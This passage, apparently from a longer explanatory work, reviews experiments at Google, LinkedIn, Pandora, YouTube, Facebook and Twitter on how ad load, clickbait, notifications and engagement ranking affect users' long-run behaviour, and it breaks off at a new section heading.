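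Whether the extra ads are a mistake therefore depends on the optimization horizon, which is how far into the future an optimizer counts outcomes. A manager who cares only about the next quarter would be right to add them, but a company that expects to be in business for ten years would be foolish to, unless it badly needs the cash now.

### Ad quality as a predictor

Google could not run a three-month study for each of the thousands of changes it considered. Its researchers wanted to predict learning from something they could measure within days, and they found that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked was the main driver. They used two measures: ad relevance, or how well the ad fits the search, and landing-page quality, or how good the page is that a person reaches after clicking. A simple model of this kind has the form

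L∞ ≈ a × (change in relevance) + b × (change in landing-page quality),

with the weights a and b estimated from earlier long studies. If a new version shows less relevant ads or sends people to worse pages, the model predicts blindness. If it improves them, the model predicts sightedness. It is an early relative of the surrogate index, which combines several early measurements to predict a later outcome.

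This finding is relevant to what happened to banners in the 1990s, because fading curiosity can't easily explain why people who saw better ads became more willing to click over three months. People seem to have learned roughly what Google's ads were worth to them and adjusted how often they clicked.

A higher ad load tends to be harmful partly because the search engine already shows its best ads, so additional slots go to weaker ones and average quality falls. Greg Linden, who worked on Amazon's early recommendation systems, makes this argument in a 2022 blog post, *Focus on the Long-Term*, and concludes that most websites show more ads than would maximize their long-term profits. His conclusion is plausible for sites that have only run short tests, but it extrapolates from one unusually well-measured company to many others.

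### A new auction and fewer mobile ads

Google holds an auction for the ad slots on each page of search results. In 2011 it changed the formula that decides which ads appear and in what order to also count the long-run effect of showing each ad. This gave more weight to users' satisfaction after the click. Suppose one ad brings in $100 per thousand showings but leads to such a poor page that users click less on later ads, which loses Google $30. Another brings in $80 and does no damage. A formula that counts only immediate revenue would pick the first ad, while one that also counts the later loss would value it at $70 and pick the second.

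Google made the larger change on smartphones, where the long-run effects were strong. Over two years, it cut the ad load of its mobile search pages by about 50 percent. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, though they give no revenue figure that an outsider could check. They add that some other websites that get their ads through Google made similar cuts.

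These changes suggest that a system built to win clicks need not wear out its audience. Google's early tests favored ads that made people less responsive. Once its researchers could predict this loss of responsiveness, they could include the prediction in the auction for every ad without waiting three months each time. Their motive was commercial, and the same method would work for a company that wanted to keep people responsive to messages that were bad for them, as long as people did not experience those messages as poor quality.

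### What Google's method could miss

Google assigned users to groups by cookie, so people who deleted their cookies could switch groups and bring their learned habits with them. This mixing would tend to make learning look smaller than it is. People whose cookies last three months may also differ from typical users. Hohnhold and colleagues think such biases are unlikely to have produced their results, because there is no obvious reason for the biases to vary with ad quality. They also found that stronger treatments had larger effects, as real learning would imply, and they found no effect in comparisons where none was expected.

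The researchers had few data points for their prediction model, despite Google's billions of searches, because each point was a study of about three months. Several of the studies also tested similar changes. A model can appear to predict a study well if it has already been trained on a near-copy, so the researchers had to group similar studies together when they checked its accuracy. They also deliberately kept their models simple.

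The model worked for changes to which ads appeared, but the effects of changing how ads looked were much harder to predict. This matters because many manipulative tricks rely on design. For example, a paler ad label could raise clicks by making people mistake ads for ordinary results, without changing any ad's relevance. The quality measures might barely change, even if people later learned to distrust the whole page.

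Experiments that randomize users also can't measure how advertisers and publishers respond. If half of all mobile ads disappear, advertisers may bid more for the remaining slots or spend their money elsewhere.

Other companies adopted Google's method, and *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper on experiments at Microsoft, describes it as the basis of current industry practice. The paper proposes an alternative that needs no special experiment. This alternative estimates learning from how the effect in an ordinary A/B test changes over time, and Microsoft used it to detect learning in many tests, some of them short. But the paper acknowledges that these estimates are more vulnerable to seasons and other outside changes, the problem that Google's extra group was meant to solve.

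### LinkedIn's version

Members of LinkedIn, the professional social network, log in, so its researchers could avoid the trouble with cookies. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) tested how members using the mobile app reacted to different numbers of ads among the posts in their feeds. The music service Pandora had already run a long experiment on audio ads, but LinkedIn followed Google's design more closely.

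LinkedIn varied the minimum gap between ads from three to nine, with six as the normal setting. About a million members stayed at each new setting for roughly three months. Another group of about 50 million normally had a gap of six but had a 0.42 percent chance of getting a different one, or about one time in 240. To estimate learning at a gap of three, the researchers took the CTR of members who always had that gap and compared it with the CTR in the rare cases when other members had it:

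learned change = (CTR with constant exposure − CTR with occasional exposure) ÷ CTR with occasional exposure.

Members who constantly saw more ads became less likely to click on them, and members who saw fewer became more likely to. The extra revenue from the higher ad load also shrank over time. But the learned effects were much smaller than the immediate ones, and the higher ad load still brought in more revenue after three months. Yan and colleagues removed the revenue figures from their graphs for confidentiality, so the size of the remaining gain is unknown. Most of the learned effects were still growing when they reported their results, so the gain could have shrunk further.

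The outcome may have been milder because LinkedIn tried to keep the quality of its ads constant and change only their number. If poor quality causes most of the harm, as Google found, extra ads of the same quality should cause less. They still caused some, which suggests that repetition alone can make people ignore ads. The experiment may have understated the effect, because members who used LinkedIn on a computer still got the normal ad load there.

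The average hid a large difference between frequent and occasional users. Among people who used LinkedIn every day, CTR initially changed two to three times as much as among people who had not visited in the past month, and then hardly changed further. The daily users may have learned so quickly that they did most of their adjusting in the first weeks. The others adapted slowly and eventually caught up. A two-week test would therefore have captured most of the daily users' response but missed much of everyone else's.

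Members shown more ads also interacted less with ordinary posts from the start, and the total then held steady for three months. But the number of people interacting with the feed kept changing, probably because less active members were drifting away. A manager who looked only at total interactions would have missed this, because daily users produce most of the likes and comments.

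## When more ads drive people away and when they do not, 2014 to 2025

Radio listeners can't scroll past ads as LinkedIn members can. They have to sit through them, turn down the sound or switch to something else. Pandora, an American internet radio service, therefore had good reason to ask whether its ads were driving people away. It tested this on almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016.

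### Nine versions of Pandora

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Pandora varied how often it played ads. When the experiment began, Pandora interrupted the music four times an hour, alternating between one and two ads per break. It randomly selected nine groups, each with 1 percent of listeners, and gave each group a different combination of three, four or six breaks an hour and one ad per break, two, or the usual alternation. Another 10 percent kept the usual schedule for comparison. New listeners joined the groups in the same proportions, and everyone stayed in their group until the end.

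People heard far fewer ads than the schedules allowed. The group scheduled for six breaks an hour with two ads each, or 12 ads an hour, heard about five. Ads could play only between songs, advertisers limited how often one person heard the same ad, and the experiment covered only the mobile app, which accounted for about 80 percent of listening. Still, the heaviest group heard 84 percent more ads per hour than the lightest. The table shows the ads each group heard and its hours of listening in the final month, with the comparison group's hours set at 100.

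| | One ad per break | One and two in turn | Two ads per break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three breaks an hour | 2.74 ads; 101.8 | 3.18 ads; 100.7 | 3.74 ads; 99.8 |
| Four breaks an hour | 3.08 ads; 101.1 | 3.63 ads; 99.8 | 4.25 ads; 98.2 |
| Six breaks an hour | 3.62 ads; 99.9 | 4.29 ads; 98.6 | 5.02 ads; 97.1 |

The effect was almost linear. Each extra ad per hour reduced listening time by about 2.1 percent and the number of days on which people listened by 1.9 percent. People listened nearly the same amount whether six ads were split into six breaks or three, though there was weak evidence that they preferred the shorter, more frequent breaks.

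Most of the lost listening came from people who opened Pandora less often or stopped altogether. An extra ad per hour lowered the share of people who listened at all in the final month by 0.9 percent, and those who still listened did so on about 1 percent fewer days. Listening time on the days they did listen fell by only 0.4 percent, perhaps because people often listen during activities of fixed length, such as a commute. A company that tracked only daily listening time among active users would have missed about four-fifths of the loss.

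### A response that took a year

In the first month or so, a 10 percent increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.2 percent. By the end of the experiment the reduction was 0.7 percent, and most of the increase took 12 to 15 months. A one-month test would therefore have measured only about a third of the long-run effect.

Goli and colleagues suggest two reasons for the delay. An extra ad or two an hour is harder to notice than a price rise, so people need time to realize the service has become worse. Listening is also a habit, and habits weaken gradually. Departures probably add to the delay, because many people who quit Pandora in month three will still be gone in month 21, along with others who left later.

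Even tripled, the effect was small. The group with the most ads heard 38 percent more ads per hour than the comparison group and listened 2.9 percent less, so by a rough calculation it still heard about a third more ads in total. On that measure, the early gain shrank slightly but did not come close to becoming a loss. The effect on profit could be different, since advertisers might pay less per ad if every listener heard more of them. The researchers' agreement with Pandora prevented them from publishing a full comparison of costs and benefits.

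### What the ordinary records suggested

Without its 21-month experiment, Pandora could have overestimated how much extra ads reduce listening. Goli and colleagues took the 18 million listeners in the comparison group and compared those who happened to hear many ads with those who happened to hear few. The simplest version put the loss of listening at 3.5 percent per extra ad, while the loss measured in the experiment was 2.1 percent. Adjusting for age, zip code and earlier listening, which should have reduced the error, raised the estimate to 6.3 percent. A more elaborate method, based on which ages and regions advertisers favored, gave 11.5 percent.

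The limits on repeating ads probably explain much of the error. Someone who listens all day uses up the ads available to them and then hears music instead, so heavy listening reduces the number of ads per hour. In the records, it looks as though hearing fewer ads made these people listen more.

Some estimates even had the wrong sign. In the simplest comparison, breaks with two ads appeared to increase listening, possibly because the people advertisers most want to reach also listen a lot. The experiment showed that more ads led to more subscriptions, but estimates from the records suggested the opposite. A manager could easily have believed those estimates, since a worse free service might put people off Pandora.

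### Listeners who paid to escape the ads

Listeners could pay $4.99 a month for Pandora without ads. Per million listeners, an extra ad per hour led to about 1,450 more subscribers at the end of the experiment, and about 3,360 more people who had not listened for two months. The balance between subscriptions and departures varied with age. Per million people aged 18 to 24, there were about 880 extra subscribers and 3,250 extra departures. Per million people over 55, there were about 2,120 extra subscribers and 2,200 extra departures, although the estimate of departures is imprecise. Goli and colleagues suspect that older listeners had more money to spend and younger ones knew more about rival services.

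Pandora ran a second experiment for 18 months from mid-2016, with more than seven million listeners and up to three ads per break. In *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, while the effect on listening again took more than a year. A six-month test would have made extra ads look better than they were, because it would have captured the full gain in subscribers but only part of the loss in listening. According to *Personalized Versioning* (2023), an earlier draft of the paper, subscription revenue rose by about 15 percent in the group with the heaviest ad load.

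The researchers then trained a model to predict how each person would respond to more or fewer ads, and used it to redistribute the ads without increasing their total number. They estimated the results from listeners who had already received, by chance, roughly the ad load the model would have chosen. Subscription profits rose by 7 percent with no loss of advertising profit. With the same schedule for everyone, Pandora would have needed over 22 percent more ads to gain as many subscribers.

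The researchers estimated, however, that the new distribution of ads made listeners 2 percent worse off on average, and the loss seemed larger among those willing to pay more. Long-run data had helped identify the listeners to whom Pandora could most profitably show more ads. Optimizing over a longer period may therefore avoid driving people away but still leave some of them worse off.

### What an annoying ad costs a website

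Websites can also lose visitors within a single session. In *The Cost of Annoying Ads*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2013) collected 72 animated ads and made a still copy of each from its last frame. When people rated how annoying the ads were, the 21 most annoying were all animated and the 24 least annoying were all still. People also complained about poorly made designs, which made them suspect a scam, and about pictures unrelated to the product, such as a dancing wizard in an ad for online classes.

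The researchers then paid 1,223 people to sort emails into categories such as spam and work. Some saw the most annoying ads beside the emails, some saw the least annoying, and some saw none. The pay also varied at random, from 0.2 to 0.6 cents per email, and people could stop whenever they liked. The researchers could therefore calculate how much extra pay would keep people working as long with annoying ads as without them.

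If people who saw annoying ads had to be paid 0.4 cents per email to sort as many emails as people who saw no ads did for 0.3 cents, the ads would cost 0.1 cents per page, or $1 per thousand pages. A website that earned less than that from the ads would be better off leaving the space blank.

Goldstein, Suri and colleagues (2014) conclude in *The Economic and Cognitive Costs of Annoying Display Advertisements* that annoying ads can plausibly cost a publisher more than they earn. In Microsoft's *The Dollar Cost of Annoying Display Ads*, Goldstein adds that at market rates, the ads in the experiment would have lost money compared with showing none. Publishers may run them anyway because salespeople often have an incentive to sell as many ads as possible now, regardless of the effect on later readership. The participants were doing a paid task on a site they had no attachment to, so the experiment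 could not measure whether readers of a favorite newspaper would put up with more or leave for good.

### Searchers who searched more with ads

An experiment at a large American search engine suggests the opposite. For two months in 2017, half of about 3.3 million users saw the usual ads. For the other half, the search engine set a higher threshold for placing an ad in the main column. This moved 17 percent of the ads in that column to less visible positions at the side of the page (Kinni 2024, *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*).

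In *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (2020, published in a journal in 2024), Sahni and Zhang found that people shown more prominent ads made 2.47 percent more searches. That figure depends heavily on a few extreme users, one of whom apparently searched about 200,000 times. Without the top 0.05 percent of users, the difference was 0.55 percent, and the typical user searched no more in one group than in the other. The study is therefore fairly modest evidence that more prominent ads increase searching, but stronger evidence that they don't greatly reduce it.

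More searches can also be a bad sign, as they were with Bing's bug, so Sahni and Zhang looked for signs that people were struggling. People who saw prominent ads also returned for more sessions, and they kept searching more after the experiment, when both groups saw the same kinds of pages again. The increase was larger among about 51,000 people who had earlier used the site to search for a rival search engine, and who should have been among the first to leave if the ads had been a nuisance.

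The likely explanation is that the ads contained information missing from the ordinary results. Search engines rank sites partly by how many other sites link to them, which puts new sites at a disadvantage even when they are good. An ad lets such a site appear immediately. When ads were more prominent, visits to the newest tenth of websites rose by 10 percent. Searching also increased most in states where the most local businesses had websites.

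Sahni and Zhang inferred from people's increased use of the search engine that they liked it more. Some researchers, including Brynjolfsson and colleagues, describe this result as higher satisfaction, but the study did not ask users how satisfied they were. The sample also underrepresented people who had used the site in the two weeks before the experiment, so the findings apply best to new and occasional users.

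### Facebook with and without ads

In the Facebook holdout, people with ads spent less time on the site than people without them, but wanted almost as much money to give it up. In the spring of 2022, nine years after the holdout began, Brynjolfsson and colleagues made people in 13 countries one offer each, worth between $5 and $100, to leave Facebook for a month. A total of 113 people did so and were paid.

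In the slides by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the gap between the groups with and without ads is not widest among people who had been on Facebook longest, as it should be if ads slowly wore people out. In the third of users with the oldest accounts, the median person wanted $46.29 with ads and $44.65 without. In the newest third, the figures were $21.64 and $23.92. Both differences could be due to chance.

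The survey could reach only people who still used Facebook. If ads had driven away the people who hated them most, the survey would understate the harm. Accounts in the two groups were similarly old, however, so there is little sign that ads made many more people leave. A bigger problem is that the study could have missed a loss that is small for each user but large in total. A loss of $1 a month per user would come to almost $35 billion a year across Facebook's 2.9 billion users. The study also compared the normal number of ads with almost none, so Facebook could not use it to justify showing more.

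### Relevance, interruption and ease of leaving

Search engines match ads to words a person has just typed, whereas a Pandora advertiser might pay to reach all men aged 25 to 44 in San Diego. This difference in relevance probably explains much of the contrast between the two experiments, and it fits Google's finding that people learn to click more on good ads and less on bad ones. It also limits what other companies can conclude from Sahni and Zhang, because the ads in that experiment had all scored well enough for the main column under the usual threshold. A search engine that wanted many more ads there would have to accept worse ones.

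Ads can reduce purchases even when they match a search. *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?*, by Moshary, reports a field experiment in which an online shopping site blocked all search ads for 3 percent of visitors. The ads reduced the total number of purchases, although they earned the site more than it lost in commissions. Perhaps a shop already knows its own sellers well enough that ads add little to its ordinary search results.

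Ads on Pandora are more intrusive than search ads because listeners have to wait for them to finish, while searchers can glance past them. A company can't assume that better targeting will make people forgive a more intrusive ad. *Online Display Advertising* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) found that people were more inclined to buy a product if its ad matched the website's content, and also if the ad was obtrusive, but that combining the two was ineffective.

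Ease of leaving matters here too, as it did with Amazon Prime. A Pandora listener could try another music service within minutes, while someone who leaves Facebook may lose touch with friends who stay. Steady use of Facebook would therefore be weaker evidence than the cash offers of whether people mind the ads. At the search engine, the people who knew of an alternative had the strongest response, which was to stay. An easy way out may therefore strengthen whatever reaction people already have. But none of these experiments varied how hard it was to leave, so this explanation rests on comparing services that also differ in many other ways.

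## Clickbait and notifications on YouTube and Facebook, 2012 to 2025

Pandora's listeners put up with ads for the sake of the music, but a website that chooses its videos or articles by how many people click on them can also disappoint people with the content they came for. YouTube chose videos this way until March 2012, and Facebook changed its ranking several times to limit the resulting clickbait.

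### How clicks select for clickbait

Large platforms decide what to show mainly by predicting engagement. For each person and each item, software estimates the chance of a click, a like, a comment and so on, and adds them up into a score:

score = a × P(click) + b × P(like) + c × P(comment) + …

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each action counts. Cunningham and colleagues describe the core of a typical ranking system as a sum like this, often with hundreds more terms. If a company sets every weight except *a* to zero, the system shows whatever people are most likely to click.

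On YouTube, people choose a video by its title and thumbnail, so they click before they can judge the video itself. Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, gave an example in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone searching for footage of a recent fight might click on a video with a thumbnail of a punch and a title about a knockout, and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would then try one video after another, and YouTube counted each attempt as a success. Bing's bug had raised the number of searches in much the same way.

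Suppose 100 people see real footage of the fight in their results. Six click, and five of them are glad they did. Another 100 see the video of the man in his living room. Ten click, and one is glad. Ranking by clicks puts the living-room video above the real footage. Records of pictures of punches getting clicks are enough to produce this ranking, even if the software has no concept of deception.

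Creators adapt too. Those who use accurate thumbnails lose viewers to rivals who exaggerate, so even honest creators have a reason to exaggerate a little. Some people made a living from misleading videos. One creator had quit his job to make them, and after YouTube changed its ranking, he called Goodrow to complain that he could no longer pay his mortgage.

### From views to watch time

On March 15, 2012, YouTube began recommending videos based on how long people watched. Daily views fell by about 20 percent in one day. Goodrow told Business Insider that the data then showed as many people visiting as before and watching for much longer. By May, the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. Over the next three years, total watch time grew by 50 percent a year.

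In a post that year, YouTube said it now favored videos that lengthened a viewer's whole visit, including time spent on whatever they watched next. Longer visits also leave more room for ads, so YouTube could serve its viewers without giving up income.

According to YouTube's post, time spent watching rose immediately, while views fell. YouTube could therefore have found the problem with a short test if it had measured minutes as well as clicks. The reports don't quite support the account, often given, that YouTube made a short-term sacrifice for a long-term gain. Cunningham and colleagues describe the later result as an increase in retention and cite a 2021 post by Goodrow, but that post contains no retention figure, and in the 2015 interview he described the number of visitors as steady.

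The growth after 2012 is also weak evidence of the ranking change's effect, because YouTube switched everyone at once and no published comparison shows what would have happened under the old ranking. Some of the rise from one minute to four may have come before March, and the whole site was growing.

### What watch time got wrong

When YouTube began optimizing for watch time, it stopped rewarding videos that people abandoned within seconds, but creators soon tried to exploit the new measure. Some made their videos shorter so that more viewers would reach the end, and others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this could backfire. In Surge AI's *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* (2022), a former employee of YouTube, Facebook and Twitter recalls that optimizing for watch time still led to needlessly long videos and to clicks on racy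 thumbnails. Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that critics inside and outside the company blamed watch time for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos.

People can also watch a video to the end and regret it. In his 2021 post for YouTube, Goodrow admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. To account for such regret, YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people don't answer, so the company trains a model on the answers it gets to predict everyone else's. It tests the model on answers it left out of the training data.

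YouTube says it refocused its recommendations on satisfaction in 2016. According to Tubefilter (2021), a user asked Goodrow in 2021 whether it was better to watch half of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one. He replied that it depended on which the viewer would find more satisfying, and that only responsibility mattered more than satisfaction.

Surveys also have weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues report that people rarely answer below four on a five-point scale, which may be why one YouTube survey offered four positive answers, up to "absolutely outstanding", and only one negative one. One platform's predictions of survey answers correlated at only about 0.2 with the real answers. Fans tend to praise whatever their favorite star uploads, and Bergen and Shaw describe angry viewers organizing to give a video bad ratings. A viewer can also sincerely like a video claiming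 that the Earth is flat. YouTube uses human reviewers for such cases, and their judgments can override satisfaction scores.

Clicks still matter because people have to open a video before they can enjoy it. YouTube tells creators to think of the title and thumbnail as billboards, suggests bold colors and intriguing facial expressions, and offers a tool for testing thumbnails against each other. Creators can use these to attract people to a good video or a bad one, so telling the two apart requires measures taken after the click.

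### Two tests that changed direction

In April 2016, Facebook also began predicting how long each person would spend reading an article after opening it. According to Fortune (2016), the company had learned from a panel of people who rated their feeds that clicks, likes, comments and shares did not fully reflect what people thought. That August, Facebook made what Fortune counted as its fourth or fifth change against clickbait in two years.

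Facebook's ranking predicted engagement but also included quality terms, which lowered the score of items that software or human raters considered poor. To measure the effect of these terms, the company ran a test called the "minimal integrity holdout", which gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer of them. The terms against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show ads, mattered most. YouTube ran a comparable test in which it added a quality term instead of removing some, lowering the scores of videos that its software classified as "trashy" or similar to tabloids.

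| Change | Early result | Later result | Where the results come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality terms | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years | Leaked company file for the first month, Jeff Horwitz's 2023 book for the later result |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout group's after three months | Goodrow, quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr |

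Both tests suggest that people react slowly to poor content. Someone who sees more clickbait probably opens more of it in the first month, and may take many more months to decide that Facebook isn't worth opening. The workshop experts surveyed by Sigerson and colleagues named changes to content quality as one of the few areas where reversals are more common.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for Facebook's loss after two years, so the loss could be tiny. The early and late results also come from different sources, a company file and a journalist's book, which may not measure activity in the same way.

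Goodrow has given two accounts of what seems to be the same YouTube test. In his 2021 post, he wrote that demoting salacious or tabloid-like videos raised watch time by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, and he mentioned no early fall. The accounts could both be right if an early loss of 0.5 percent became a gain of the same size. But the matching figures are suspicious, because a mistake in retelling may have created or hidden the reversal. A published graph of the daily results would settle the question.

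Neither test measures how publishers and creators would respond to a new ranking. If Facebook had dropped its clickbait terms for everybody, publishers would have written more clickbait, and the harm could have been greater than in the holdout.

Better recommendations can bring gains without an initial loss. Sigerson and colleagues also describe a YouTube experiment of more than four months in which more varied recommendations on the home page increased the number of people who watched at least one video a day. The effect was positive early on and grew.

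### Fewer notifications

Facebook tested a filter that let through only the phone notifications it considered relevant. According to Sigerson and colleagues, who cite the company's analytics team, people with the filter spent less time on Facebook than people without it at first, but more after a year. Their summary does not include the size of either effect.

A plausible explanation is that each alert brings a few people back that day but teaches others to ignore alerts or turn them off. This would be the same kind of learning as ad blindness. However, the published summary doesn't include how many people turned off notifications, and the filter may have helped in other ways, such as by making each visit more worthwhile.

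Counting clicks on notifications has another flaw, which has nothing to do with learning. The people most likely to tap a notification are often those who would have opened the app anyway. What a company gains from sending one is

gain = P(visit with notification) − P(visit without notification).

Suppose Ana taps four in ten of the notifications she gets, but they raise her visits only from 95 days in 100 to 96. Ben taps only one in ten, but they raise his visits from 20 days in 100 to 27. A system trained on clicks will favor sending notifications to Ana, even though they barely affect how often she visits.

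Instagram, which belongs to the same company, replaced a model based on CTR with one that estimated this gain. Meta (2022) reports that it then sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that adding variety let the company cut the number again and raised engagement rates. The second result is harder to interpret, because a rate usually rises when a company stops sending its least appealing messages, even if total visits stay the same or fall.

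### What happens without engagement ranking

Experiments have consistently found that people use a feed less when it shows the newest posts first, which suggests that engagement ranking doesn't mainly fill feeds with junk. When Facebook tested a roughly chronological feed in 2018, people's time on the site was down by 3 percent after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In the larger 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, time spent fell several times as much over three months. Twitter has kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 study found that they saw about 38 percent fewer posts per day than other users.

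Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have run such comparisons for months or years and that the losses in time and retention lasted. This is strong evidence against the idea that engagement ranking generally increases immediate use but drives people away later. For most people, predicted clicks and likes seem to be a fairly good guide to what will bring them back, at least compared with no predictions.

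The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of engagement, though, because the ranked feeds also used quality terms and the chronological ones often had some filters. Facebook's chronological feed in 2020 increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 percent, so some of its users may have left because of spam that the ordinary feed would have hidden. The experiments also provide no evidence about a ranking that uses engagement but gives more weight to quality.

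Cunningham argues in *Ranking by Engagement* that adding quality predictions increases retention further. He says platform executives care more about retention than clicks and would give up a lot of engagement for a small rise in retention. Participants in a workshop he helped run also thought that actions requiring effort, such as writing a long comment or saving a post, predicted retention better than quick ones. If so, a company can do better than ranking by raw clicks while still using engagement.

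Looking only at posts that people saw can make engagement and quality seem opposed, even if the two are unrelated among all the posts available. If a feed shows a post only when it is very engaging or very good, the less engaging posts it shows will tend to be good, since they would not have appeared otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but workshop participants still believed, partly from unpublished data, that the conflict between engagement and quality was real and often large.

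Optimizing for retention would not remove everything people find objectionable. Cunningham separates low-quality content, such as scams and misleading headlines, from what he calls sensitive content, which includes nudity, hate speech and partisan speech. Low-quality content gets clicks but drives people away, while sensitive content often gets clicks and brings people back. A system optimized over a longer period would therefore tend to show less low-quality content and more sensitive content.

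### Clicks without interest

Even a click on an accurate headline can be a poor sign of interest. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun et al., 2026) distinguishes two states that ordinary records don't capture. Hesitation is uncertainty about whether something is worth the effort. In tolerance, people start something out of curiosity and continue for a while after realizing they aren't interested. A person might watch a video at double speed to see whether it improves, or open a dozen product pages and buy nothing.

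Zou and colleagues ran two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people. Nearly everyone reported hesitating over recommended items. Many said they wasted time on items that turned out not to interest them, which the researchers call tolerance, and that this reduced their trust. In records from shopping and short-video platforms, people who showed more signs of tolerance were less active. Disappointment may have driven them away, or they may have browsed half-heartedly because they were already losing interest.

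An experiment on a video platform with millions of users provides better evidence. Researchers relabeled these half-hearted views in the recommender's training data so that they no longer counted as full successes. The share of people who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67 percent. That was the best of several results, and next-day return is a short-term measure, but it suggests that some recorded clicks were misleading as training data and that the company could correct for them with little effort.

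### What Twitter users said they wanted

Economists often infer what people want from their choices, and call this revealed preference. What people say they want is their stated preference. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American Twitter users joined a study and installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one's tone, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

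The tweets chosen by the engagement ranking were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 68th percentiles. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, and they left readers with a worse opinion of that side. Participants wanted to see the engagement ranking's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations more than the newest ones. Among political tweets, they rated the engagement ranking's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest ones.

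The engagement ranking made readers feel somewhat happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back. This was the only one of their five main predictions to fail. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the site, so people evidently kept reading the feed even though they said they would rather not see its political tweets.

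The researchers also sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. The tweets in this simulated feed were happier and less hostile than those in the engagement ranking, but largely because the feed left out tweets from the other side. Hostile tweets about the reader's opponents were about as common in both. If Twitter ranked tweets by stated preference, its users might see fewer upsetting tweets but also fewer views they disagree with.

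The study captured a single moment, so it can't show whether people would use the preferred feed more or less after six months. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also rated 20 tweets one by one, which is quite unlike scrolling, though that may also be why their answers were more considered.

A later study of X suggests that some of the mismatch comes from the ranking rather than from the accounts people follow. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared these with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking favored had a correlation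 of −0.15 with the users' own.

People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with. Replies matched their values much less, and for Democrats the relationship was slightly negative, probably because people often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so someone who argues with a post may get more posts like it. This explanation is tentative because it is based on only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and the researchers did not test it by changing the weights.

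### A model of two minds

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan have proposed a model of how people can keep using something they would rather use less. The model treats each user as having two minds with inconsistent preferences. The impulsive one, which psychologists often call "system 1", responds to whatever is on the screen. The other, "system 2", considers whether the time is well spent. System 2 may decide to open an app for a good reason, but system 1 can then keep the person using it.

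A simplified version shows the consequences. Suppose a visit begins with n useful minutes, each worth b points more to the person than whatever else they would have done. After that, each further minute costs them c points, but impulse carries them into another minute with probability p. On average they stay for p/(1 − p) extra minutes, so the length of the visit, T, and its value to the person, V, are

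T = n + p/(1 − p)

V = bn − cp/(1 − p).

With b = 2 and c = 1, a company could change its app in several ways:

| Version of the app | Useful minutes (n) | Chance of another minute (p) | Average length of visit | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.80 | 9 minutes | 6 |
| More useful | 10 | 0.80 | 14 minutes | 16 |
| More tempting | 5 | 0.90 | 14 minutes | 1 |
| More tempting still | 5 | 0.92 | 16.5 minutes | −1.5 |

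People stay equally long with the second and third versions, but one is far better for them than the other. A company that knows only how long visits last can't tell them apart, even if it wants to make its users happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan conclude that more engagement can make people better or worse off, depending on the kind of content that produced it.

The model is also consistent with the reversals at Facebook and YouTube. In the fourth version, each visit leaves the person worse off. If they realize this, system 2 will keep them from opening the app, and the company will lose a user after first gaining minutes of use. In the third version, the visit is still barely worthwhile, so they keep coming back even though it has lost five-sixths of its original value to them. A company that optimized for retention over many years could avoid the fourth version and still end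 up with the third.

An early draft of the Twitter study (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes that the paper presenting the model suggests ways for a platform to detect when it serves people's impulses at the expense of what they value on reflection. The draft also describes a "System 2 recommender", which learns from when people return to a platform. Return visits should reveal more about what people value than time spent does, if people open the app deliberately. Notifications weaken that assumption because they can prompt people to open the app on impulse.

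## How often short-run and long-run results disagree, 2012 to 2026

The reversals at Facebook and YouTube became well known because they were surprising, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. A platform with more than ten million monthly users typically runs between 10,000 and 100,000 experiments a year. If one in a hundred reversed, a platform running 10,000 experiments would have 100 reversals a year, enough examples for books and conference talks, even though its two-week results would show the right direction 99% of the time.

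### A day with 26 experts

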